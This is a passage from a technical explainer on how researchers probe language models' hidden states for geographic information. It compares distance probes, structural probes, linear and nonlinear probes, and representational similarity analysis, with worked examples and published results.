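p̂ᵢ = Whᵢ + b, p̂ⱼ = Whⱼ + b, d̂ = ‖p̂ᵢ − p̂ⱼ‖

If the probe predicts latitude and longitude, the haversine formula replaces the last step. Gupta and colleagues did this with word vectors in 2015.

The method works well for long distances but badly for short ones. Suppose the probe's errors for two places are independent, with a root-mean-square size of 800 km each. On a flat map, the squared errors add to the squared distance on average, so the estimated distance is about √(5,000² + 800² + 800²), or 5,130 km, for two cities 5,000 km apart, and about 1,140 km for two cities 100 km apart.

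A probe's errors for neighbouring places are often correlated. If a probe shifts all of Portugal 500 km to the north, the predicted distance between Lisbon and Porto is still right because the two errors cancel. If a probe recovers only the country, it puts Lisbon and Porto in the same spot, and the predicted distance is zero.

### Learning a map that preserves distances

A probe can also learn distances without being trained on coordinates. Hewitt and Manning (2019) developed this method in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* to test whether hidden states contain a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", an example from the companion post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "chef" is one link from "was",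 and "store" is four links away even though it is right next to "was".

Their structural probe is a table of weights B that transforms the hidden states so that distances between them match distances in the tree:

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The researchers start from arbitrary weights and adjust them step by step so that, for all pairs of words in each training sentence, the squared distance between the two words gets closer to the true number of links between them. They use the squared distance because it worked better than the distance itself. This can work because, if every link in a tree has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them.

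With hidden states from layer 15 of BERT-Large, the tree reconstructed from the predicted distances had 82.5% of its links correct. The best baseline, which passed word vectors through a network with random, untrained weights, reached 59.8%. Hewitt and Manning use this gap to argue that the probe cannot simply learn grammar by itself. They also varied the number of rows in B, which sets the number of dimensions in the transformed hidden states. More than 64 or 128 rows brought no improvement, although the original hidden states had up to 1,024 dimensions. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies the method to English grammar with 64 rows, and *H-Probes* (2026) uses a variant with five rows for positions in trees that reasoning models search through.

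For geography, three rows could be enough for B. If a linear probe can recover x, y and z from hidden states, its weights already work as B, because the straight-line distance between two decoded points is the distance through the Earth. The target should then be this distance too, because no arrangement of points in ordinary space reproduces surface distances exactly. For example, places on opposite sides of the Earth are 20,000 km apart on the surface but only 12,700 km apart in a straight line.

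A probe trained only on distances does not determine which way is north, because rotating or mirroring the globe leaves every distance unchanged. If the test pairs are held out at random, almost every place in them will also appear in the training pairs. A thousand places, for example, form 499,500 pairs, and each place appears in 999 of them. The test pairs therefore need to consist only of places that were absent from training.

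Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, extend the idea to any shape a researcher can describe by its distances. Their method finds weights W that minimise:

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are hidden states and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two items in the proposed shape. Tiblias and colleagues fit the weights for several shapes and compare the errors on held-out items. Most of their experiments concern time. For calendar dates, the distances can describe a straight line, on which 31 December is as far as possible from 1 January, or a circle, on which they are neighbours. Longitude can also be treated as a line or a circle. The scores of rival shapes are often close, so the researchers use statistical tests to decide between them. They also tried a geography task and found that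 different models shared the same structures.

### Joining two hidden states

The third method looks the most direct. The researcher puts the hidden states of two places end to end and trains a probe to predict the distance from the combined list. For a linear probe this gives:

d̂ = u·hᵢ + v·hⱼ + b

Here u and v are lists of weights. This probe can fail completely even when every hidden state contains the exact position of its place.

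In a toy example, a country is a straight road 100 km long. Two towns lie at positions s and t, chosen independently and uniformly at random along the road. Each town's hidden state is its position. The probe has to predict the distance between the towns, |s − t|.

When two towns are both at 0, or both at 100, the distance between them is 0. When one is at 0 and the other at 100, in either order, the distance is 100. A weighted sum cannot fit these distances, because its predictions for the two pairs with distance 0 must add up to the same total as its predictions for the two pairs with distance 100.

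Over the whole road, a town at position 0 is on average 50 km from the other town, a town at 50 is 25 km away, and a town at 100 is 50 km away again. The average distance falls and then rises by the same amount, so its correlation with the town's position is zero. The best linear probe therefore gives both towns' positions zero weight and always predicts the mean distance, 33.3 km, so its R² is 0.

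A nonlinear probe needs only two ReLU units:

|s − t| = ReLU(s − t) + ReLU(t − s)

For towns at 70 and 20, the first unit gives 50 and the second gives 0. The structural probe also solves the problem with a single weight of 1, because it subtracts one hidden state from the other and squares the result.

*Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured the same effect in networks that plan routes. These networks receive the coordinates of points on a map as numbers, and their first step only multiplies the coordinates by weights. After this step, a linear probe on the joined states of two points predicted the distance between them with an R² of −0.0003. When the probe also received the products of matching entries s and t in the two states, R² rose to 0.71. The products help because (s − t)² = s² + t² − 2st, and no weighted sum of s and t contains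 the term st. In one network, a later stage repeatedly combines the current point with the remaining ones. A linear probe at that stage reached 0.94 to 0.999 without any products, since the network had already done the nonlinear step.

Intermediate scores are harder to interpret because a hidden state may also encode, in a form a linear probe can read, how remote a place is. Remote places are far from most others, so remoteness helps to predict distances without any comparison of the two places. Knowing each place's average distance to the others exactly would raise the linear probe's R² to 0.2 on the 100 km road, and to about 0.25 for points spread evenly over a square. Zhang and colleagues got 0.25 and 0.20 from the final encoder layers of two of their networks, which is about what remoteness alone would give.

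A linear probe's failure to recover distances is not evidence that a model stores positions in a nonlinear form. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a model trained on descriptions of an invented city. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of single places from this model with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. When predicting distance from joined hidden states, a linear probe reached an R² of only 0.20, while a nonlinear probe reached 1.00.

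## What does it mean when a nonlinear probe beats a linear one?

A linear probe on the joined hidden states of two places fails to predict the distance between them because distance is not a linear function of their coordinates. When the target is a place's coordinates, researchers disagree about whether a nonlinear probe does better. Gurnee and Tegmark found almost no difference and concluded that Llama-2 represents space linearly. In the same year, Chen and colleagues found that nonlinear probes consistently beat linear ones. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of object positions, takes the usual view that a significant gap between the two probes would indicate a nonlinear representation. But the gap also depends on how the researcher defines the target and fits the probes.

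### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that a neural network represents each feature of its input as a direction in its hidden-state space. A feature is any property a researcher might look for, such as the gender of a noun or the latitude of a city. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the term's current use to work from 2022 and count 11 new papers using it in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

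The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis covers all features, and it has known counterexamples. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) showed in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week on a circle and use the circle for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day five days after Friday. The weak version covers only some features, so no counterexample can refute it.

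Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name one model, one layer, one feature, one set of inputs and a tolerated error. For example, the claim could be that Llama-2-70B, at 60% of its depth, linearly encodes the coordinates of Gurnee and Tegmark's world places. Their probe left 9% of the variation unexplained, so the claim holds at a tolerance of 10% but fails at 5%. The same claim about the New York places fails at both tolerances.

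### Decodable by a weighted sum, or stored along a direction?

A successful linear probe shows that a weighted sum of the hidden state's values predicts latitude. The linear representation hypothesis is the stronger claim that the model stores latitude along one direction, so that moving ten degrees north adds the same numbers to the hidden state wherever the move starts.

A linear probe can predict latitude even if the hidden states have no direction that corresponds to north. Suppose that hidden states have one entry per country, so that every place in Denmark is (1, 0, 0), every place in Tunisia is (0, 1, 0) and every place in Kenya is (0, 0, 1). A probe with the weights 56, 34 and 0 predicts the latitude of all three countries approximately. Moving from Kenya to Tunisia changes the last two entries, while moving from Tunisia to Denmark changes the first two, so no single direction corresponds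 to north. The latitudes are only in the probe's weights, which come from the training labels.

Gurnee and Tegmark describe this case and conclude cautiously that space is represented linearly, "or at the very least" is linearly decodable. They conjecture that the model has a mesh of reference points at several scales, rather than a simple latitude direction, and represents each place as a mixture of the nearest points. A linear probe would work on such a mesh as it does on the three countries, by giving each reference point its own latitude.

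### A nonlinear probe on Llama-2

Most earlier evidence for linear representations concerned features with a few possible values, such as whether a statement is true. Location is continuous, so Gurnee and Tegmark checked their ridge regression against an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 units. These are the R² scores at 60% of each model's depth:

| Model | Probe | World | United States | New York City |
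|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Linear | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| | MLP | 0.897 | 0.819 | 0.204 |
| Llama-2-13B | Linear | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| | MLP | 0.916 | 0.824 | 0.230 |
| Llama-2-70B | Linear | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |
| | MLP | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.312 |

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* calls the improvement from ridge regression to an MLP probe minimal, which is fair for R², but the reduction in error is less negligible. On the world dataset, the MLP lowers the unexplained share of the variance for the 70B model from 0.089 to 0.074, which is 17% less squared error. The reduction is 13% for the 7B model and 19% for the 13B model. So in all three models, the MLP finds something on the world map that ridge regression misses.

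On New York, the MLP did worse every time. For the 70B model, it has about 2.1 million weights, 128 times as many as the linear probe, but only about 16,000 training places. A network that large can learn patterns in the training set that don't hold for new places. The MLP trailed the linear probe by the most in the study on a time task, dating newspaper headlines with the 7B model, where it scored 0.467 and the linear probe scored 0.564.

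### Chen and colleagues' experiment

Chen and colleagues used two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). DeBERTa-v2 processes text in both directions, while GPT-Neo, like Llama-2, processes it only from left to right.

The places came from a public database of world cities, restricted to the 100 countries with the most entries. The researchers spelled each name as in its original language ("São Paulo", not "Sao Paulo") and added the city's administrative district, to distinguish London in England from London, Ontario. They put each name and district into the prompt "The latitude and longitude of X is". They represented the city after each layer by the average hidden state of all the tokens, including those of the prompt.

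They trained the probes with two losses, a loss being the measure of error that training minimises. One was the squared error in degrees, as in Gurnee and Tegmark's work. The other was the great-circle distance between the predicted and the true location, from the haversine formula. For the squared error, the best linear probe follows from the ridge regression formula with the penalty λ set to zero:

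T = (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀY

H holds the averaged hidden states and Y holds the coordinates. The great-circle loss has no closed-form solution, so that probe was fitted by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps.

The researchers evaluated every probe with ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the cities into ten parts and measuring the loss on each part after training on the other nine. The linear probes improved with depth up to about the 12th layer with either loss, but their maps differed. On GPT-Neo, the squared error produced shapeless blobs of cities, with China and Japan mixed together, while the great-circle loss put each country's cities roughly on its own territory.

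They tried nonlinear probes with a grid of depths and widths. On the 12th layer of both models, validation loss fell steeply as the probes got wider, then levelled off. Extra depth helped up to about three probe layers. The larger probes consistently beat the linear one, by more on GPT-Neo than on DeBERTa-v2. Results were similar on other model layers. The researchers note that this contradicts Gurnee and Tegmark, and that very flexible probes may overfit.

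### Why might the two studies disagree?

The two experiments differ in almost every respect, and nobody has yet tested the differences one at a time. But the published results give evidence about some of the possible causes.

The advantage of nonlinear probes does not shrink as Llama-2 models grow. On the world set, the MLP gained 0.016, 0.020 and 0.015 as the models went from 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests smaller models, some with as few as 87 million parameters, on predicting the locations of landmarks from photographs. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer gave no significant gain for any of them, so small size alone does not produce a gap, at least for models that process images.

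Size and training text may still matter for language models. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment on two models in which a weighted sum could turn one hidden state into another for pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer pairs, such as a company and its chief executive. Less training could therefore mean less linear structure for place names too. Gurnee and Tegmark ran their MLP probe only on Llama-2. Running both their linear and MLP probes on the Pythia models, some of which are about the size of GPT-Neo and were trained on the same text collection, would test this directly.

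Averaging hidden states over tokens is a plausible reason for a nonlinear probe to beat a linear one, though this is conjecture. In GPT-Neo, the prompt's opening words come before the city's name, so their hidden states are identical for every city and carry no information about location. Only the hidden states of the name and the word after it do. If the average excludes padding, a long name such as "London, London, City of" dilutes that information by a different amount than a short one. A linear probe cannot correct for dilution that varies from city to city, but a nonlinear probe could, in principle, estimate the length of the name and rescale. Gurnee and Tegmark avoided the problem by using only the last token.

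The wording of the prompt is a less likely cause, since asking Llama-2 for coordinates left the linear probe's score about the same.

Without a penalty on large weights, a linear regression on n examples with d entries per hidden state has a larger squared error on new examples than the best possible weighted sum. If the entries are normally distributed, the excess averages d/(n − d − 1) of that sum's squared error. GPT-Neo's hidden states have 2,048 entries, so the excess would be 7% with 30,000 training cities and 26% with 10,000. Gurnee and Tegmark's MLP reduced the squared error on the world set by 13 to 19%, so leaving out the penalty could by itself produce a gap of about that size.

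It cannot fully explain Chen and colleagues' result, because they scored the grid with the great-circle loss and did not use the formula for that loss. But gradient descent converges slowly when entries are strongly correlated, as they are in hidden states, and a linear probe that stops training too early looks worse than it should. A linear probe with a tuned penalty, trained on the same averages, would show how much of the gap remains.

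Too few training examples per dimension hurt a linear probe that has no regularization penalty, and they hurt a large network even more. Gurnee and Tegmark's table fits this, because the MLP did better than the linear probe on the world set, which has about 32,000 training places, and worse on New York, which has half as many. But New York's places are also obscure, and the hidden states contain little information about them. A clean test, which neither study ran, would use the same places and vary only the number used for training.

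Network depth may explain some of the difference between Gurnee and Tegmark's results and those of Chen and colleagues. Gurnee and Tegmark tried a single hidden layer, while Chen and colleagues found gains up to about three. However, more flexibility does not always help. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compares a linear probe with a network of two hidden layers on spatial relations in captions. On simple word counts, the network did worse.

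The great-circle loss removes the jump in longitude at the 180th meridian, so a prediction of 185 degrees east counts as correct for a place at 175 degrees west. Chen and colleagues' nonlinear probes still beat the linear ones with this loss, so the jump cannot be the main reason for their gap. It may explain some of Gurnee and Tegmark's gap, because they used squared error. If so, the MLP's advantage should be larger for the world than for the United States, where a flat map is nearly correct. It was larger with the 13B and 70B models, but slightly smaller with the 7B model. Training both probes on the globe coordinates x, y and z would test this explanation, but neither study tried it.

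### What a gap can mean

Suppose that a model's hidden states contained the exact position of every place on a globe, as three entries x, y and z, and that the places were spread evenly over the Earth's surface. A linear probe for latitude would then reach an R² of 0.99, because z is the sine of the latitude and the sine is almost straight over that range. For longitude, the best linear probe would reach only 0.56. A nonlinear probe could calculate the longitude from x and y exactly and score 1. (With real places the linear score would be higher, since few of them are in the Pacific, where the longitude jumps.)

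In this example, the linear probe fails on longitude even though the position is stored along three straight directions. The same probe would be perfect if the target were x, y and z. The circle of weekdays is similar. Each day's two coordinates on the circle are easy to read off, but a weighted sum that has to predict the day as a number from 1 to 7 reaches an R² of only 0.66. Engels and colleagues explain that such a circle is linear in that it lies in a flat plane within the hidden states, but nonlinear in that no single line contains it. A gap between the probes therefore depends on both the hidden states and the chosen target.

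The same effect appears in work on Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs. A linear probe on a small network trained on records of Othello games identified a disc's colour with only 62 to 75% accuracy, which could look like evidence for a nonlinear code. Lee and colleagues recount that a linear probe reached 99% when researchers instead tested whether the disc belonged to the player about to move. Colour depends on both whether the disc belongs to that player and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot combine the two in the way required.

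The remaining possibility is that the nonlinear probe solves the task by itself, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes for this reason. In its preliminary tests, nonlinear probes were more accurate overall but led to the same conclusions about which models and layers did best.

This risk is higher in Chen and colleagues' design than in most, because every input names the city's district. A random split puts cities from the same district in both the training and test parts. A network that picks up the word "Ontario" and learns where Ontario is will do well on every new city there, even if the language model contains no information about the city's position. A linear probe can use the same shortcut if the district is encoded linearly, but the network can also use it if the encoding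 is nonlinear. Training the same probe on shuffled targets, as in a control task, would give some idea of how much it can learn on its own.

### What the absence of a gap can mean

When both probes do equally well, the simplest explanation is that the model stores latitude and longitude along two directions, but equal performance doesn't prove it. The three-country example would also show no gap, because the weighted sum is already perfect.

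A linear probe can score almost as well as a nonlinear one even when the map in the hidden states is strongly curved. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* describes hidden-state components that vary in waves across geographic space, which together put places on a curved sheet. If the hidden states contain enough of these waves, a linear probe can closely recover flat coordinates by taking a weighted sum of them.

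Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on increasing numbers of principal components, starting with the strongest few. Spearman's rank correlation rose much faster than R². They took this as further evidence that the model represents space explicitly, in its own coordinate system, which the probe then has to convert. A curved sheet would produce the same pattern, because the strongest components would put the places in roughly the right order but with distorted spacing, and the weaker ones would correct the spacing.

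Equal scores can also mean that the information is missing, or that the nonlinear probe had too few examples to find it. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, models trained on images alone located landmarks much less accurately than models trained on images and text. The researchers suspected that the image-only models might encode location nonlinearly, but nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones. This makes it more likely that the image-only models contain less information about location, but one kind of nonlinear probe cannot rule out every nonlinear encoding.

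### Is the map inside recent models curved?

A few studies from 2025 and 2026 directly examine the shape that places form in the hidden states, instead of inferring it from the performance gap between linear and nonlinear probes.

Tiblias and colleagues gave three small instruction-tuned models texts in which three people each live in a different city, ending with "The person who lives closest to [name] is". They then applied their distance-fitting method to the cities' hidden states, testing four shapes: a flat map, a cylinder, a sphere, and an arrangement that follows distances along the Earth's surface. The scores are for held-out cities, and higher is better.

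| Model | Sphere | Best other shape |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.29 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.14 | 1.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.25 | 2.07 |

The sphere scored best in all three models, but only by a small margin. The fitted weights could map each country to its correct place on any of the four shapes, as in the three-country example, so a good score for the sphere does not show that the hidden states already contained a sphere. The models were also bad at the task. Only two of the three people could be the answer, so guessing between them would be right half the time, and the models were right 49 to 55% of the time.

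Feuerstein and colleagues tested whether longitude forms a loop in the output vectors of a commercial Google embedding model. They divided large cities into three stretches (Manhattan to Budapest, Budapest to Tokyo, and Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan) and compared the model's ordering of the cities with the true ordering using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one. The Pacific stretch scored highest, at 0.85, and the other two scored 0.79 and 0.45.

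Vectors that only separated Asian from American cities would score at most about 0.5, so the model also ordered cities within each group. A flat map centred on Greenwich would reverse these orders, because it would put Los Angeles further from Tokyo than Manhattan is. This favours a loop over a flat map. But each input named the country as well as the city, and the researchers say only that the model may be capturing a circular longitude. They are still working on a direct test.

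The strongest evidence for a curved map concerns the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that a sphere fitted the representations of star positions better than a flat chart, although a linear regression was enough to read the positions out. If places on Earth are also represented on a sphere, that would matter for the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues suggested that latitude and longitude might be two independent one-dimensional features, but a sphere can't be split into independent features because x, y and z constrain one another.

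Tools for finding curved structure are still immature. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trains networks from scratch on tasks about cities, deliberately using a flat map instead of a globe. It notes that extracting nonlinear structure from hidden states remains an open challenge.

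## How does representational similarity analysis compare hidden states with a map?

Linear and nonlinear probes learn weights from known coordinates, so some of their success may come from those weights. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) fits no weights and only compares distances between hidden states with distances on Earth. But it counts every entry of the hidden state equally, including those unrelated to geography.

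### A method from neuroscience

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed representational similarity analysis to relate brain measurements, behaviour and computational models to one another. These are hard to compare directly because the numbers in one kind of data have no counterparts in another.

*Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (Mur, Meys and colleagues, 2013) uses RSA to compare brain activity with similarity judgments. Brain scans recorded activity at 316 points in a region that responds to objects while people looked at 96 photographs. Other people arranged the same photographs on a screen, putting similar objects close together. No point in the brain corresponds to a position on the screen, but both data sets give a distance for each of the 4,560 pairs of photographs, so RSA compares those distances. The two lists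 of distances correlated at 0.39.

Researchers cannot compare a hidden state with a map entry by entry, because none of its 4,096 entries need correspond to latitude. They therefore build two dissimilarity matrices, which are tables with one row and one column per place. One holds the distances between the places' hidden states, and the other holds the distances between the places on Earth.

### Four cities and their six pairs

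The analysis starts with a choice of places and one hidden state for each. N places form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and every pair needs a distance in the hidden states. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, list Euclidean and correlation distance among the popular measures, and studies of language models often use cosine distance:

Euclidean distance = √Σₖ(hᵢₖ − hⱼₖ)²

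cosine distance = 1 − hᵢ·hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

Euclidean distance depends on the length and direction of the hidden states, while cosine distance depends only on their direction. Correlation distance is the cosine distance after subtracting the average of each hidden state's entries from that hidden state.

This example uses invented hidden states with only two entries each: Tokyo (5, 3), New York (3, 5), Shanghai (6, 2) and São Paulo (1, 2). The distances on Earth are real and come from the haversine formula. The rank of each distance is in brackets.

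| Pair | On Earth, km | Euclidean | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo–Shanghai | 1,760 (1) | 1.41 (1) | 0.024 (2) |
| New York–São Paulo | 7,680 (2) | 3.61 (3) | 0.003 (1) |
| Tokyo–New York | 10,850 (3) | 2.83 (2) | 0.118 (3) |
| New York–Shanghai | 11,870 (4) | 4.24 (5) | 0.241 (5) |
| Tokyo–São Paulo | 18,530 (5) | 4.12 (4) | 0.156 (4) |
| Shanghai–São Paulo | 18,570 (6) | 5.00 (6) | 0.293 (6) |

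Spearman's correlation uses the differences D between the two ranks of each pair. For the Euclidean distances, four of the six pairs are one rank out, so the squared differences add up to 4:

ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35) = 0.89

Kendall's correlation, τ, compares each pair of rows in the table, which gives 15 comparisons. In 13 of them, the row with the longer distance on the Earth also has the longer distance between hidden states. In the other two, the order is reversed, so τ is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73.

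The cosine distances happen to give the same two scores, but with a different error. New York and São Paulo become the closest pair because their hidden states point in almost the same direction, although one is more than twice as long as the other.

Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations because there is usually no reason to expect that twice the distance in one matrix means twice the distance in the other. But ranks discard the size of the differences between distances. The first two pairs differ by 5,920 km and the last two by only 40 km, less than the possible error from treating the Earth as a perfect sphere, yet both differences count as one rank.

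The choice between Spearman and Kendall matters when one matrix contains many equal values, such as one with 0 for two places in the same country and 1 for any other pair. In simulated data from Nili and colleagues, Spearman's correlation gave two such simplified matrices higher scores than the true one. τ_A, the version of Kendall's correlation calculated above, gave the true matrix the highest score. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* also recommends τ_A, or a version of Spearman's correlation that breaks ties at random.

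### Testing significance by shuffling the labels

An ordinary significance test assumes that the six pairs are independent observations. Only 12 of the 720 possible orders of six items give a Spearman correlation of 0.89 or more, so the p-value would be 0.017. But the six distances come from only four cities, and changing São Paulo's hidden state would change three of them. In a set of 100 countries, each country belongs to 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so one unusual hidden state affects 99 distances. Georgia's might be unusual, for example, because the country shares its name with an American state. A test that assumes the 4,950 distances are independent would make even very weak correlations appear significant.

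A Mantel test accounts for the dependence between matrix entries by shuffling the labels. The researcher repeatedly reassigns the hidden states to the cities at random and recalculates the correlation each time. The distances between the hidden states don't change, so every shuffled matrix has the same dependence between its entries as the real one. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the true one, whose correlation is at least as high as that of the true assignment.

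Four cities can be assigned in 24 ways. In the example, the true assignment scores highest, so the p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. The second-highest score, 0.83, comes from swapping Tokyo with New York and Shanghai with São Paulo.

With four cities, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.042. Nili and colleagues set a minimum of seven items, which have 5,040 assignments, and their software requires 20. For larger sets, researchers test a random sample of the assignments. Mur and colleagues sampled 10,000, and *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), which studies how models represent numbers, used the same number for every layer.

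The comparison has to leave out each city's distance from itself, which is zero in both matrices. The worst of the 24 assignments has a Spearman correlation of −0.77. With the four zeros included, the same assignment would score 0.60, because the smallest entries would be in the same positions in both matrices. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* uses a simulation to show that these entries can produce convincing correlations between unrelated data sets. The effect shrinks as the number of places grows, because the zeros become a smaller share of the entries.

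### Country distances in GPT-Neo

Chen and colleagues ran RSA on 100 countries. They located each country at the average latitude and longitude of its cities and compared the distances between countries with the distances between their hidden states in GPT-Neo's 24th layer. They calculated Kendall's τ separately for each country, rather than once over all pairs, to test whether the countries near it on Earth were also near it in the hidden states. They then averaged the 100 values.

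| Distance between hidden states | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Based on Spearman correlation | 0.202 |
| Cosine | 0.207 |
| Euclidean | 0.213 |

The choice of distance measure made almost no difference. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.21 means that distances between hidden states and distances on the Earth have the same order in about 60% of comparisons. For example, given two other countries, the one whose hidden state is closer to France's would also be geographically closer to France about six times out of ten, compared with five out of ten for guessing.

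The correlation was significant for 5 of 20 countries, and Chen and colleagues call the findings "not highly robust or conclusive". Their introduction describes a high correlation for city names in DeBERTa-v2, but they give no figure for it.

The significance test probably covered only those 20 countries. If each country had been compared with 99 others, any τ above about 0.13 would be significant by the usual formula. The average τ was 0.21, so far more than a quarter of the countries should have passed. With 19 others, the threshold is about 0.33. The formula is also unreliable here because it treats a country's distances to Norway and Sweden, for example, as independent.

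### Cities in the same country

Liétard and colleagues made a simpler comparison that doesn't use geographic distances. They calculated the cosine similarity for every pair of cities in their set, then averaged it separately for pairs in the same country and pairs in different countries. The last column shows the average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) for pairs in different countries divided by the average for pairs in the same country, calculated from their rounded figures.

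| Model | Same country | Different countries | Gap | Ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 1.6 |
| BERT | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 1.4 |
| BERT-Large | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 1.5 |
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| RoBERTa | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 1.2 |

In every model, cities in the same country are more similar to each other than cities in different countries, but the gap is large only for Word2Vec, whose vectors are static. In GPT-2, almost any two cities have a similarity of about 0.9.

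Liétard and colleagues connect this crowding to anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states in the higher layers of a language model to point in roughly the same direction. Such hidden states have a large part in common and a smaller part that differs between them. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but without the shared 10 it would be −1. The inputs probably added to the shared part, because Liétard and colleagues put every city into the same three sentences, such as "He lives in X", and attention can carry information from the other words into the hidden state of the city's name. This doesn't affect Word2Vec, which represents each name without a surrounding sentence.

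The gap therefore understates what the crowded models contain. A large shared part shrinks all the cosine distances by about the same factor, so their ratio is a fairer comparison. By that measure, BERT-Large separates countries almost as well as Word2Vec, and GPT-2 is still the weakest. The ratios for GPT-2 and RoBERTa-Large are rough, since a rounding error of 0.005 matters when the distances are around 0.1. A researcher can also subtract the average hidden state of all the places before calculating cosine similarity, or use Euclidean distance, in which the shared part cancels. Uniform shrinkage doesn't affect rank correlations.

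The comparison depends only on country membership. It treats the pair Lisbon and Madrid the same as Lisbon and Tokyo, so a model could have a large gap without any information about where the countries are.

### When RSA and a probe disagree

A linear probe could use GPT-Neo's hidden states to place cities roughly in the right countries, while RSA on the same model gave a τ of only 0.2. The same hidden states can produce both results.

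Suppose each of the four cities has a hidden state with three entries. The first two are the city's latitude and longitude divided by 100. The third is unrelated to location and might reflect how often the city's name occurs in the training text.

| City | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 0.36 | 1.40 | 20 |
| New York | 0.41 | −0.74 | 30 |
| Shanghai | 0.31 | 1.21 | 12 |
| São Paulo | −0.24 | −0.47 | 5 |

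A linear probe recovers latitude with weights (100, 0, 0) and longitude with weights (0, 100, 0), with an R² of 1. However, the Euclidean distances between hidden states depend almost entirely on the third entry. Shanghai and São Paulo, the pair furthest apart on Earth, are the closest in the hidden states, at 7.2, and New York and São Paulo are the furthest apart, at 25.0. The Spearman correlation between the hidden-state distances and the distances on Earth is −0.26.

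The problem does not go away with more places. If thousands of places are spread over a flat map in a bell-shaped cloud, and a third, unrelated entry varies three times as much as each coordinate, the squared distances in the hidden states correlate with those on the map at 0.16. If the third entry varies ten times as much, the correlation is 0.01. A linear probe without a penalty would score 1 in both cases, because its weights can make up for any difference in scale. (A heavy ridge penalty would hurt the probe too, since small entries need large weights.)

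Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, measured how often regression and RSA identify the features that generated a simulated set of responses. Each method chose between the true features and a rival set that replaced some of them. When the researchers raised the correlation among ten irrelevant features from 0.2 to 0.8, regression still chose correctly in about 94% of the simulations, but the accuracy of one version of RSA fell from 91.6% to 76.1%. Adding irrelevant features that were independent of one another did not cause a similar drop. This suggests that irrelevant variation harms RSA most when it lies along a few strong directions, as in the four-city example.

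Gao and colleagues also rescaled the principal components of the features to have equal variance. This did not affect regression, because its weights can undo the rescaling, but it made RSA worse. With Euclidean distances and one type of simulated response, RSA performed close to chance.

RSA can also give a low score to two networks that do the same thing. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used Euclidean RSA to compare small networks trained on simple and complex features. Two networks that both calculated whether a sum was odd or even looked less similar to each other than to networks that calculated only simple linear features. Euclidean distance depends on how much each feature varies, which may not match how important the feature is to the network's computation.

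RSA can also score higher than a linear probe. If the hidden states contained only the three globe coordinates x, y and z, the Spearman correlation would be 1, because the straight-line distance between two places always increases with the distance along the surface. On the same hidden states, a linear probe for longitude would get only the R² of 0.56 calculated earlier.

### Reweighted RSA

Between RSA, which has no weights, and a probe, which can combine the entries freely, lies a method that learns one weight per entry. Kaniuth and Hebart, in *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis*, present it as a way to improve the fit between computational models, brains and behaviour. For hidden states and squared Euclidean distance, it can be written as:

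dᵢⱼ² = Σₖ wₖ(hᵢₖ − hⱼₖ)², with every wₖ ≥ 0

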